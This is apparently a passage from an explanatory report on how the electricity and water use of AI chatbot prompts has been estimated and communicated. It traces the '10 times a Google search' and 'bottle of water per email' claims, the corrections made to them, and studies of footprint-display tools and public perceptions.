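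All four studies used equivalents selected for being familiar, helpful or relevant. None tested equivalents chosen to persuade, such as comparing $100 million to thirty cents per person to make it sound trivial, or to a private jet to make it sound extravagant. A reader could remember a slanted comparison for six weeks, use it to catch a misprint, and still misjudge whether the amount matters.

### Light bulbs and cups of water beside ChatGPT

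Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *GPTFOOTPRINT*, built a browser extension that shows ChatGPT users a running total of the energy and water their queries use, expressed as hours of lighting a bulb and cups of water. As the total grows, the units change to miles in a Tesla, then to bathtubs and hot tubs of water, which keeps the numbers small. To protect privacy, the extension doesn't read the queries, but counts each one as 2.9 Wh and 16.9 mL. The energy figure is 12 times Google's median.

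Nine students used the extension for a week. On average, they rated how much they had learned at 4.1 out of 5, and their concern about the impact of their ChatGPT use rose from 3.0 to 3.6. Several described shock or guilt. But their total number of queries rose by 18.6%. Four students used ChatGPT less, four used it more and one used it the same amount. The sample was small, and one student's use rose by 1,500% because of "necessary writing", so the study is weak evidence of how the extension would affect use in general.

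It also isn't clear that the students learned anything accurate, because they rated their own learning and nobody tested it. One called the display eye-opening because "it was more water than I drink in a regular basis". At 16.9 mL per query, 59 queries use about a litre. Students in an earlier pilot averaged six queries a day, or about 100 mL, less than half a cup. This student may have been an unusually heavy user, or may have compared several days of queries with one day of drinking.

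The extension also displays an "Eco Score" out of 100, which was clearly designed mainly to change behaviour. Graves and colleagues set the scale so that a typical user would fall just below a "good" score, because they reasoned that a difficult but achievable goal is motivating. A query sent within a minute of the last one lowers the score by 13 points, and a query sent more than an hour later lowers it by 7, although the extension assigns both the same energy and water use. A student who reads the score as a measurement of environmental harm will therefore be misled.

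### Energy grades and efficient modes

Klesel and Messer ran a randomised experiment, which gives much better evidence about behaviour. They asked 365 UK adults to choose between two AI models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. About half also saw energy grades like those on European fridges, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model. Of those who saw the grades, 39.3% chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7% of those who didn't.

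The paper reports this as a more than twelvefold increase in the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds rose from about 0.05 to about 0.65, while the share of people choosing the efficient model rose about eightfold. That is still a very large effect, but readers who take "twelve times the odds" to mean "twelve times as many people" will overestimate it.

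The set-up probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Without the grades, participants had no reason to pick a model with fewer stars. They were also doing a ten-minute task for £1, so a worse answer would have done them little harm.

Both choices actually led to the same model, GPT-4o mini, so neither gave worse answers. Yet among the people who saw the grades, those who picked the "efficient" model were less satisfied (a median of 5.33, against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00, against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning that people who expected worse answers perceived them as worse. That is plausible, but participants chose their own model, and people who choose the efficient one may tend to give lower ratings.

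The researchers had also expected people who chose the efficient model to use it more, as if they had earned the right to. The median was 4.5 prompts for that group and 4 for the other, which isn't a significant difference. But the experiment had very little chance of detecting a small effect, so it can't rule one out.

This experiment is evidence only about behaviour, because people can respond to an energy grade of F without learning how much energy a prompt uses.

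Patkar and colleagues had eleven volunteers use an experimental chatbot for five days. It showed the estimated energy of each answer in a unit the volunteer had picked, such as phone charges or minutes of running a fridge, and let them switch between three models. The volunteers sent 56% of their 278 prompts to the most efficient model, and the researchers estimate that they used 47% less energy than if they had sent every prompt to the most powerful one. However, the study had no comparison group, and the volunteers might not have used the most powerful model every time even without the energy estimates.

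The volunteers saved an estimated 145 Wh in total, or about one phone charge each. One said that energy figures alone didn't help much, and asked for "something that speaks a bit more to the heart". A comparison could easily do that by making one phone charge seem larger than it is.

*When LLMs Slow Down* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would wait longer for an answer with lower carbon emissions. The participants, 89 computer science students, tried a default mode and five "eco modes". When the eco mode produced text at about half the normal speed, students preferred it to the default about 45% of the time. At a tenth of the normal speed, fewer than 5% did. Nearly two-thirds of the students said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly.

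### Savings per query and per year

The eco-mode interface expressed its carbon savings as plastic bottles, car travel and light bulbs, and students rated these comparisons higher than abstract units. It showed the savings for a year, assuming 1,217 queries, because savings per query were "very small" and might be hard to interpret.

A yearly figure is reasonable for someone choosing a default setting, since that choice will affect a year of queries, as long as the screen states the number of queries and the benchmark also covers a year. For someone deciding how to ask one question, the same figure is 1,217 times too large. It is also a little worrying to use a yearly figure because the saving per query is too small to interpret, since people may be right to conclude that the saving is small.

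The mildest eco mode saved an estimated 14.6 kg of carbon dioxide a year. Kim and colleagues mention that a typical car emits 4.6 tonnes a year, so the saving is about 0.3% of a car's yearly emissions, or slightly more than one day's worth. With that context, the yearly total isn't especially misleading.

A bigger problem is the saving that the interface multiplied, which it assumed to be about 12 grams per query. At the paper's rate of 380 grams per kilowatt-hour, that is equivalent to 32 Wh of electricity. Google's median prompt uses 0.24 Wh and would emit about 0.09 grams at the same rate, so no eco mode could save 12 grams on it. A year of such prompts would emit about 110 grams, or 13 minutes' worth of the car's annual emissions.

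This comparison is rough, because Google's prompts go to a different model and the 0.09-gram figure excludes hardware manufacturing. But those differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 130. A more likely reason is the default mode, which assumes that four processors work on one request at a time, while commercial services process many requests together. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real data centres are more complex. They advise designers to emphasise relative differences and warn that overstating exact savings can contribute to greenwashing.

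Students may also have learned the wrong reason for the savings from the interface. Some said it had shown them a trade-off between fast answers and green ones. But by the paper's formula, slower processing in the mildest mode reduces the electricity per request by only about 5%. Most of that mode's saving comes from sending the request to a data centre where electricity produces 22% less carbon, which adds only 150 milliseconds.

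Other tools let people see the large total effect of AI use without mistaking it for the effect of one prompt. *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* (2026) describes EcoPrompt, a system for children that includes a calculator and a farming game. The calculator estimates the energy, water and carbon for each prompt, while the game lets children explore how repeated AI use adds up and affects a shared environment. Bahi's database comes with a calculator that converts a day of someone's AI use into watt-hours, then scales it up to a billion users.

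### Understanding without change, and change without understanding

Research on food labels goes back further than research on AI footprints, and it suggests that better understanding often has little effect on behaviour. *Demystifying CO2* (Filipowicz, Shamma and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of calorie counts in American restaurants. Customers became better at estimating the calories in different dishes but didn't consume fewer calories. Across studies, nutrition labels more generally reduced calorie intake by 6.6%.

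People can also change their behaviour without understanding the numbers. In a study of ride-sharing and car rental that Filipowicz and colleagues describe, people preferred the options with lower emissions, but the actual amounts of carbon dioxide didn't influence their choices. They seem to have used the figures only to see which option emitted less. The energy grades in the UK experiment could work the same way.

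A designer who wants people to pick the efficient model may therefore need only to show them a grade, but one who wants them to know how much energy AI uses will have to test their estimates. No such test before and after use was reported for any of the AI tools described above. An increase in guilt or in efficient choices doesn't show that people's estimates became more accurate, since an exaggerated footprint could produce both.

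The review also questions the value of everyday equivalents, arguing that a mixture of trees, gallons of petrol and other benchmarks may confuse people comparing activities. It recommends using carbon dioxide everywhere until it becomes as familiar as calories. People in the ride-sharing study preferred carbon figures to equivalents, although they admitted they didn't know what the amounts meant. The students in the eco-mode study preferred the equivalents. These preferences don't show which format would make people more accurate.

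### What people believe about AI's footprint

The survey by Patkar and colleagues is one of the few to ask for estimates of size, but its figure of 88.3% for users who misestimated has a problem besides the choice of source for a Google search's energy use. The figure equals 68 of the 77 respondents, the same number who said a ChatGPT query uses two, five or ten times as much energy as a search. So it appears to include the 25 people who chose ten times, the answer that best fits the paper's own figures, and to exclude the four who said a query uses the same energy or less. If "ten times" counts as correct, 47 people (61%) were wrong, and five more said they didn't know.

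People who answered correctly might have remembered the answer from news coverage. *Misinformation by Omission* found that 53 of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use repeated the tenfold ratio or the 3 Wh estimate behind it.

Another question was how many prompts use as much energy as fully charging an iPhone 14. The paper's answer is 30 to 40, but the options were 20, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so none was correct. Thirty-six people chose 20 or 50, the options on either side of the paper's range. Twenty-one chose 1,000 or 10,000, which implies that a prompt uses at most a twenty-fifth of the energy the paper estimates. Such a large underestimate is better evidence of misperception than the 88.3%, although the researchers say the questions measured perceived understanding rather than factual accuracy.

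Larger surveys cover awareness and concern. For *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* (2023), Verasight asked 1,000 people whether they knew that an average conversation needs about 16 ounces of water. Ten per cent said yes, 66% said no and 25% hadn't heard of ChatGPT. Because the question included the figure, the survey can't show how much water people believed a conversation used, and many respondents saw the figure there for the first time.

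The Engineer's *UK public oblivious to AI energy use* reports a late-2024 survey for the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which found that 16% of the public knew about the environmental effects of large language models. This figure doesn't show how large people thought those effects were.

AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 41% of 3,154 US adults were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 29% for meat production, 29% for cryptocurrencies and 23% for air travel. The figure for AI was 45% among college graduates and 25% among people without a high school degree, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) reports that the overall figure had risen to 53% by the following year, and that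 AI was still the greatest concern of the four.

Americans who ranked AI first could be reacting to how fast it is growing, or to its local effects, since 63% were very concerned about what data centres would do to electricity prices. The ranking therefore doesn't show that they think AI has a larger footprint than meat or flying. People also tend to underestimate the footprints of meat and flying. Fortune (2025) quotes Madalina Vlasceanu of Stanford University, who found that people give too much weight to low-impact actions such as recycling and too little to flying and eating meat. AI could therefore rank first partly because people underestimate other industries' footprints, even if they don't overestimate AI's.

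ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI’s environmental costs* (2026) describes online focus groups in which people were more likely to remember vivid comparisons, such as claims that one prompt is enough to kill a tree and that generating a sentence is like pouring five litres of water down the drain. Five litres is about 5,000 times the water used for Google's median prompt, even counting water used by power plants, and about 110 times Mistral's much higher figure. Focus groups can't show how many Australians believe these claims. The researchers recommend making AI's impacts more visible and relatable, but the tree claim already does that, so writers who follow this advice will also need to check the numbers.

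## The energy of one prompt, counted in Google searches and seconds of television

The claim that a ChatGPT prompt uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search combines a figure from 2009 with a 2023 remark about money rather than electricity.

### Where 0.3 and 3 watt-hours came from

Google (2009) published the search figure in a blog post responding to a much higher estimate, that a typical search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle. The company put the average search at 0.0003 kWh, or 0.3 Wh, and added that an adult's body burns about that much energy in ten seconds. Comparisons with this figure later made ChatGPT look wasteful, although Google had published it to show that a search uses hardly any energy.

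People disagreed from the start about what the figure for a search should include. Google gave 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide per search, while Alex Wissner-Gross of Harvard had given 7 grams. Willison (2009) writes in *Leo Hickman on the carbon cost of Googling* that Wissner-Gross seemed to have divided all of Google's emissions, including those from spare capacity, by the number of searches, whereas Google counted only the servers that processed the query. Google's boundary was a little wider, because its post also mentions work done before a search, such as building the index.

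In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The Reuters report, which VOA carried, was about the threat to Alphabet's profits. De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, later multiplied Google's figure of 0.3 Wh per search by Hennessy's ten to get about 3 Wh per exchange.

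This works only if electricity makes up the same share of the cost of a search and of a chatbot answer, which is doubtful. In de Vries's own scenario for adding a chatbot to every Google search, the servers would lose $33 billion in value a year and use 29.2 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 29.2 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $2.9 billion, so a chatbot answer was expensive mainly because the chips were expensive.

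De Vries made a second calculation that didn't depend on Hennessy. Patel and Ahmad (2023) had estimated in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers. If each draws 6.5 kW all day, they use 564 MWh a day, and dividing that by 195 million daily requests gives 2.9 Wh per request. De Vries described this as "at most" 2.9 Wh, since it assumes that every server always runs at full power. So 3 Wh had some support as an upper limit for ChatGPT in early 2023, but the search figure was still 14 years old.

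Later reports soon dropped the "at most". In 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, compared 2.9 Wh for a prompt with 0.3 Wh for a Google search and called the difference "10x". The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credited the ratio to EPRI and Goldman Sachs, and AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) credited it to the International Energy Agency. The research group Epoch AI traces the widely cited 3 Wh to de Vries, but readers could easily have taken the three organizations' figures for independent findings.

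In a Euronews article, Trindade Pereira (2025) applied the figures to 9 billion searches a day and reported an additional demand of nearly 10 TWh a year. Multiplying 2.9 Wh by that many searches gives 9.5 TWh, but if prompts replaced the searches, the additional demand would be 8.5 TWh, because the searches already use 0.3 Wh each. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 2.9 Wh figure.

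### A tenfold correction

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) recalculated the energy of a prompt for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Epoch AI assumed an answer of 500 tokens and 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, for a total of 100 trillion. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the answer would take about a tenth of a second of one chip's time. Chips that serve chatbots run well below full speed, and Epoch AI assumed 10%, which makes it about one second. Each chip, with its share of the server and the building, accounts for up to 1,500 watts, of which Epoch AI assumed 70% on average:

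1 second × 1,500 watts × 0.7 = 1,050 joules ≈ 0.3 Wh

The length of the answer explains most of the difference from the older estimate, which was based on 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Epoch AI also assumed a somewhat smaller model and a newer chip running at less than full power. None of these inputs came from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Epoch AI acknowledges that other reasonable assumptions would give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh, which puts the old figure near the top of the range.

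In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate, but it's hard to know how much it supports that estimate. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, asks whether a "query" means one exchange or a whole conversation, and Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman didn't explain what the figure included or how it was calculated.

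Altman compared a prompt's 0.34 Wh with the energy an oven uses in a little over one second, or an efficient light bulb in a couple of minutes. His oven comparison implies a power of about 1.1 kW, whereas the 4 kW oven in Gilbert's comparison with roast potatoes would use the same energy in only 0.3 seconds. Willison (2025) converted 0.34 Wh into 5 to 10 seconds of Netflix, using the two ends of an older estimate for streaming. A 100-watt television would use that much energy in 12 seconds. All of these comparisons make a prompt seem small, so choosing among them matters much less than choosing between an appliance and a Google search.

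Hannah Ritchie, who writes about environmental data, has corrected the 3 Wh figure she used in earlier articles. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025), she said it was possibly ten times too high, and that she had been happy to err on the side of overestimating. But the old figure still circulates. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (August 2026) reproduced a chatbot's answer to support the organisation's own estimates, and cited de Vries's 2023 work as a sign that those estimates might be ten times too low.

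### The search in the ratio

If a prompt and a search each use 0.3 Wh, the ratio is 1. At least one paper still gives the ratio as "ten times" after the correction, because it also lowers the figure for a search.

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query and compared it with a 0.30 Wh search, so the query used 1.4 times as much. Patkar and colleagues got their ratio of nearly ten by using 0.04 Wh for a search. The two papers roughly agree about the prompt. Almost all of the disagreement is about the search:

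| Energy of one prompt | Ratio to a 0.30 Wh search | Ratio to a 0.04 Wh search |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 Wh (de Vries) | 9.7 | 73 |
| 0.42 Wh (Jegham and colleagues) | 1.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.34 Wh (Altman) | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.24 Wh (Google's median Gemini prompt) | 0.8 | 6 |

Patkar and colleagues cite Altman for the prompt's energy use but don't explain their figure of 0.04 Wh for a search. That figure would follow if Google's servers had become about 7.5 times more efficient since 2009, which is plausible. If so, the ratio of ten is roughly right today, but only because the original figures for the prompt and the search were both about ten times too high.

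Epoch AI says a search might also use more energy than it did in 2009, since searches may have become more complex and Google now adds AI-written summaries to some results. A search with such a summary is partly a chatbot query, so it is not a fully independent benchmark for a chatbot's energy use.

The figures also don't cover quite the same work. Google's 2009 figure included building the search index, while the usual figures for a prompt exclude training, the long computation that produces a model before anyone can use it. Both are preparation that every later request relies on, though an index and a trained model are different kinds of thing. Leaving out training makes the prompt's energy use look lower in the comparison.

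### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

Google's August 2025 study used measurements from the company's own machines, a large advantage over outside estimates based on chip specifications. For each model behind the Gemini app, including the small models that sort and route prompts, Elsworth and colleagues recorded how much power the computers drew and how long they ran. They added the building's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts. The result was 0.24 Wh per prompt, of which the AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and building overhead for 0.02 Wh each.

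The figure excludes training, data storage, the user's device and the internet connection between the user and Google. It covers only text prompts, not requests for images or video (Axios, *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*, 2025).

Google's median is one model's average energy per prompt, not the median energy of individual prompts. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt, from lowest to highest, and published the average for the model that served the middle prompt in that order. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a small model that averages 0.2 Wh, 30% to a larger one that averages 1 Wh, and 10% to a model that averages 10 Wh. Google's method gives 0.2 Wh, while the mean is 1.42 Wh, about seven times as much. If the most demanding model averaged 100 Wh, Google's method would still give 0.2 Wh.

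A few prompts with very long texts, or on models that few people use, consume a disproportionate amount of energy. Elsworth and colleagues argue that the mean would therefore misrepresent a typical person's use, so they chose the median. The median is reasonable for someone wondering about their own short questions, but the company's total electricity use depends on the mean, which the paper doesn't give.

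The ratio between a prompt and a search isn't fixed. In the same study, Google reports that the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. This implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, or 26 times Google's old figure for a search, so "ten times" may have been an underestimate for Gemini that year. Google attributes most of the fall to better models, including smaller ones. The median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, so moving many users to a smaller model can lower it suddenly, even if the most energy-intensive requests use as much energy as before.

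Google's comparison with television assumes a 100-watt set. With the 130-watt, 65-inch set that Jegham and colleagues use as a benchmark, one prompt would equal 6.6 seconds of television instead of 8.6. Both choices are fair, but how many prompts resemble the one Google measured matters more.

### Reasoning models, agents and video

Reasoning models generate long intermediate text before they answer, and every token uses energy. Jegham and colleagues estimated the energy use of 30 models from the speed of their public services and assumptions about the hardware. A short query used about 0.1 Wh on GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest OpenAI model they tested, and 7 Wh on o3, a reasoning model. With a long document as input, o3 used 39 Wh, give or take 20. The highest of these estimates is about 380 times the lowest, yet a user could reasonably call each request "one prompt".

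These estimates depend on guesses, such as how many requests a server handles at once. Jegham and colleagues equate a long query to o3 or to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with running a 130-watt television for 20 to 30 minutes, but their own averages give 18 minutes for o3 and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. They also equate a day of medium-length GPT-4o queries, about 10 Wh, with charging two smartphones. By the figures Patkar and colleagues use, fully charging an iPhone 14 takes about 12 Wh, so a day's queries wouldn't quite charge one phone.

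*How much energy does AI really use?* (Peters, 2025) mentions an estimate of up to 40 Wh per prompt for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and notes that the estimate didn't use internal data. Such numbers are better treated as a sign that a prompt can use a hundred times Google's median than as an average for any product.

The energy use of coding agents is even harder to express in prompts. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, so one instruction from a person can lead to dozens of requests to the model, each of which may include a lot of code. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis *Is a compute crunch coming?* models agents' requests as having 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. Even its "general" request has 8,000 tokens of input, far more than the short question behind the 0.3 Wh estimate.

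Those are token counts, but Epoch AI's 2025 article gives a rough way to convert them to energy. It estimated that GPT-4o would need about 2.5 Wh for a request with 10,000 tokens of input and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000. At those rates, a single request from an agent could use as much energy as a hundred ordinary prompts. The true figure is probably much lower, since newer chips and methods handle long inputs more efficiently, and a service can store its work on a long text and reuse it in later requests. An agent that makes dozens of requests would still use far more than 0.3 Wh per task, but a reliable multiple would require measurements of actual tasks.

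For video, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems, cites a study in which generating a video took 30 times as much energy as generating an image and 2,000 times as much as generating text. This is good evidence that nobody should use a text prompt to represent video. The ratio can't be reliably applied to Google's 0.24 Wh, which would give 480 Wh, or nearly five hours of television, because the text task in that study may have used much more or less energy than Google's figure. The energy a particular video takes also depends on its length and resolution.

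Even in the small chatbot trial by Patkar and colleagues, the most powerful model handled a quarter of the prompts but used 89% of the estimated energy, and three of the eleven volunteers accounted for 77%. An estimate of 0.3 Wh per prompt remains reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot a few short questions a day, but each instruction from a programmer who leaves agents running all afternoon could use hundreds of times more.

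### From one prompt to a billion

ChatGPT's users sent about a billion messages a day in early 2025. Epoch AI calculates that answering them takes a constant 12.5 MW, at 0.3 Wh per message. The older estimate of 2.9 Wh per message would give 121 MW. With 300 million weekly users, Epoch AI's estimate comes to about 1 Wh per user per day, compared with more than 28,000 Wh for an average American household.

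A small share of demanding requests would raise the total considerably. If 1% of messages used 40 Wh each and the rest used 0.3 Wh, the mean would be about 0.7 Wh and the total 29 MW, with more than half of the electricity going to that 1%.

Jegham and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation for GPT-4o. They assumed 772 billion queries in 2025, a fifth of them medium-length and the rest short, and estimated that these would use 392,000 to 463,000 MWh over the year. They compare this with the electricity use of 35,000 American homes, which is about 0.03% of the more than 130 million households in the United States. Even with a total, readers need a second benchmark, such as the number of households in the country, to tell whether it is large.

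AI as a whole uses much more electricity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI data centres in the United States used about 11 TWh in 2024, or 0.3% of the country's electricity, and mentions forecasts of around 10% by 2030. At a constant 12.5 MW, all of ChatGPT's messages worldwide would use 0.11 TWh a year, about 1% of the American total for AI data centres. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different sources, but text chat at 0.3 Wh per message clearly can't account for most of AI's electricity use. The rest includes training, images and video, and companies' recommendation and advertising systems. Gilbert suggests that individuals' use of language models may be as little as 3% of all AI use.

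Energy use can be tiny per prompt and large in total for two reasons. A billion small amounts can add up to a large one. The total also includes many things besides the prompts people have in mind, so adding up every short question to a chatbot would not account for all of it.

Lower energy use per prompt also doesn't guarantee lower total energy use. A 33-fold improvement saves nothing if people send 33 times as many prompts, or move to tasks that need 33 times as much computation. De Vries warns of this rebound, as do Jegham and colleagues: greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, so people use it more. Google's overall emissions had risen 51% since 2019, largely because of the manufacture of hardware for AI, according to Newswav's *Using Google's AI prompt akin to five drops of water*. People who had heard only the comparison with nine seconds of television would probably not have guessed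 this increase, though it doesn't contradict Google's figure for a prompt, because it covers a longer period than the 33-fold fall and includes much more than chatbots.

### Reassurance and alarm

Critics began accusing technology companies of using everyday comparisons to minimise their footprint soon after the 0.3 Wh estimate for a Google search appeared. When a Google executive compared searches with newspapers, orange juice and cheeseburgers, The Register's *Google blames cheeseburgers for destroying the planet* (2009) mocked him for implying that these items were worse for the planet than a vast network of data centres. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* makes a more specific objection to Altman's figure, which is that people may send ChatGPT many more requests than they used to send Google, and that agents and reasoning models need more computation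 for each one.

Those on the other side object that "ten times" makes readers feel guilty about a trivial amount, since a ratio doesn't show whether either quantity is large. Someone who sends 100 short prompts a day uses about 30 Wh at the current estimate, or 0.1% of an average American household's daily electricity. Even at the old estimate of 3 Wh per prompt, it would be 1%. Gilbert sees little sense in discouraging chatbot use on environmental grounds and would rather people insulated their homes.

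The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI, which did the most to bring down the 3 Wh figure, doesn't dismiss concern about AI's total electricity use, and Gilbert wants companies to disclose more about the energy used to develop their models. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, likewise calls the energy of typical chatbot use negligible "so far" but adds that AI's energy implications still matter.

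The evidence favours the people who say a short text prompt uses a trivial amount of electricity, and no plausible figure for a Google search would change that. But the critics are right that a median for text prompts is a poor guide to the growth of an industry that increasingly sells agents and video. Google could settle part of the argument by publishing a mean and a total alongside the median. It must already have the data, because its method divides each model's total energy by that model's number of prompts.

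## The claim that one AI-written email uses a bottle of water

In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that ChatGPT used half a litre of water to answer 20 to 50 questions. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that ChatGPT used slightly more than that to write one short email. Both estimates came from the same research group, which converted electricity into water in nearly the same way. The second estimate was higher mainly because the group assumed 35 times as much electricity per response.

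### Half a litre for a batch of answers

Danelski (2023), in *AI programs consume large volumes of scarce water*, announced the first estimate on the university's behalf. The estimate came from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, which multiplies the energy a response needs by the water evaporated per unit of energy at the data centre and at power plants. The current version of the paper widens the range to 10–50 medium-length responses per 500 mL bottle. These figures are for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT.

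Li and colleagues had little information about the energy. OpenAI had published one rough figure, that GPT-3 needed about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages of text, or 4 Wh per page. They assumed 4 Wh for a request with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. Microsoft, which ran GPT-3, had published cooling and overhead figures for its data centres. For the American average, the calculation is

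on site: 4 Wh × 0.55 L/kWh = 2.2 mL

power plants: 4 Wh × 1.17 × 3.14 L/kWh = 14.7 mL

where 1.17 is the building's overhead. The total is 16.9 mL per response, or about 30 responses per bottle, and 87% of the water evaporates at power plants. This leaves out training, which took an estimated 5.4 million litres, as much as 320 million responses.

The paper's range of 10 to 50 responses per bottle comes from differences between places. A response uses 47.5 mL of water in Washington State and 7.1 mL in Ireland, where a 500 mL bottle would cover 70 responses, more than the paper's maximum of 50.

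Washington's figure is so high because the state gets most of its electricity from dams, and the paper counts water that evaporates from the reservoirs behind them. Andy Masley, an independent writer on AI and the environment, objects in *I might have found the specific way* that this water would evaporate whether or not a data centre bought the electricity. Masley calculates that excluding it would lower Washington's figure to about 5.5 mL. Reservoirs also account for roughly half of the power-plant water in the American average, so leaving them out would lower that average from 16.9 mL to about 9.6 mL.

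The 4 Wh could be wrong in either direction. Li and colleagues consider it conservative, because a smaller model, Llama-3-70B, used about 10 Wh per medium-length request in tests on newer chips. Goedecke, in *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml*, points out that OpenAI's figure was for a page of text, but the paper applied it to a request, which is usually shorter. Li and colleagues kept the full 4 Wh to allow for reading the user's input and for the parts of the server that OpenAI had probably left out.

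### One email, 519 millilitres

In September 2024 the Washington Post published Verma and Tan's *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, about the resources GPT-4 needs to write a 100-word email. Shaolei Ren, who led the Riverside research, calculated for them that one email takes 519 mL of water and 140 Wh of electricity. Verma and Tan warned that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify" and referred readers to the Riverside paper for the full method. But the paper has no estimate for GPT-4 and says only that later models could use substantially more energy than GPT-3, so readers had no way to check the 140 Wh.

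The conversion from energy to water seems to follow the paper. Its American rates give 517 mL for 140 Wh if the overhead is left out. Ren had presumably already included the overhead in the energy figure.

The energy figure is much harder to believe. Masley points out that a server running GPT-4 drew about 10 kW, so 140 Wh would occupy the whole machine for 50 seconds, although such servers handle many requests at once. The figure also implies an implausible total. ChatGPT's users sent about a billion messages a day in early 2025, and answering them at 140 Wh each would have taken 51 TWh a year, nearly five times the previous section's estimate for all AI data centres in the United States in 2024. Most of those messages went to a newer model, so this isn't a direct test of GPT-4, but 140 Wh clearly couldn't be the average for ChatGPT.

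### Retracing the 140 watt-hours

Ren never published the calculation, so Masley tried to reconstruct it from a podcast interview and a later paper. In the interview, Ren said writing two emails with GPT-4 used as much energy as driving a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. The car uses about 273 Wh per mile, so each email would take about 137 Wh. Ren also said he had extrapolated from smaller models, using a rumour that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

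The later paper estimated that Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, used 17 Wh to write 500 words. At that rate, a 150-word email would take 5.1 Wh. GPT-4 was supposedly about 26 times as large, and multiplying 5.1 Wh by 26 gives about 133 Wh, close to the published figure.

Masley identifies four ways in which this method would overestimate the energy:

| Suspected error | Size of the overestimate |
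|---|---|
| Treating all of GPT-4's parameters as active, when the same rumour held that it used only about 280 billion at a time | 6 times |
| Assuming that energy rises in proportion to the length of the answer | 1.5 times |
| Starting from tests on hardware set up less efficiently than a commercial service | 4 to 20 times |
| Using the energy for a 150-word email as the figure for 100 words | 1.5 times |

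Multiplied together, these errors make the estimate 54 to 270 times too high, so the email would need 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. Masley acknowledges that the errors aren't fully independent.

The second correction looks mistaken. In the reconstruction, Ren's team scaled a measurement of a medium-length answer up to 500 words, and Ren then scaled the result down to 150 words, both in proportion to length. The two steps largely cancel, so a mistake in the first wouldn't inflate the final figure. Without that correction, the email needs 0.8 to 3.9 Wh, and the bottle figure still overstates its water use by 36 to 180 times.

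Masley also finds that the corrected figure for on-site water, about 0.3 mL, is close to Google's five drops. That figure assumes energy use near the bottom of the range. At the top, 2.6 Wh, it would be 1.4 mL.

The reconstruction fits Ren's public remarks well, so it is probably at least partly right. But it is still an inference, and Ren hasn't confirmed the individual steps.

### What Ren has said since

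Ren has accepted that the bottle estimate is out of date. Nautilus' *How much of a problem is AI's water use* reports his explanation that models have become more efficient. In correspondence with Masley in May 2026, Ren estimated that an average chatbot prompt uses about 15 mL of water including power plants, with about 5 mL of that used at the data centre.

In a July 2026 interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, published as *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, Masley said that Ren no longer agreed with the statistic "at all". Ren may reject the bottle figure for current chatbots, but the reported reason is later improvements, which would make the 2024 estimate outdated, not wrong when it was made.

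The new estimate may also be high for a short question. At the water rates in the Riverside paper, 15 mL corresponds to about 3.5 Wh, more than ten times the recent estimates for a typical text prompt. Ren could have longer requests or less efficient services in mind. According to the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*, he told science writers in November 2025 that nobody knows the true footprint of a query.

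Some uses of AI today probably evaporate a bottle of water. At the paper's rates, using about 120 Wh of electricity evaporates 500 mL. That is enough for 400 prompts at 0.3 Wh each, but only three requests with very long inputs, which Epoch AI estimated at 40 Wh each. A programmer running several agents could plausibly use that much electricity in an afternoon.

### How the conditions disappeared

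The original claim was about a specific model and a specific number of responses. The amount of water depended on place and time, and it included water used at power plants. As people repeated the claim, they left out these conditions, often one at a time.

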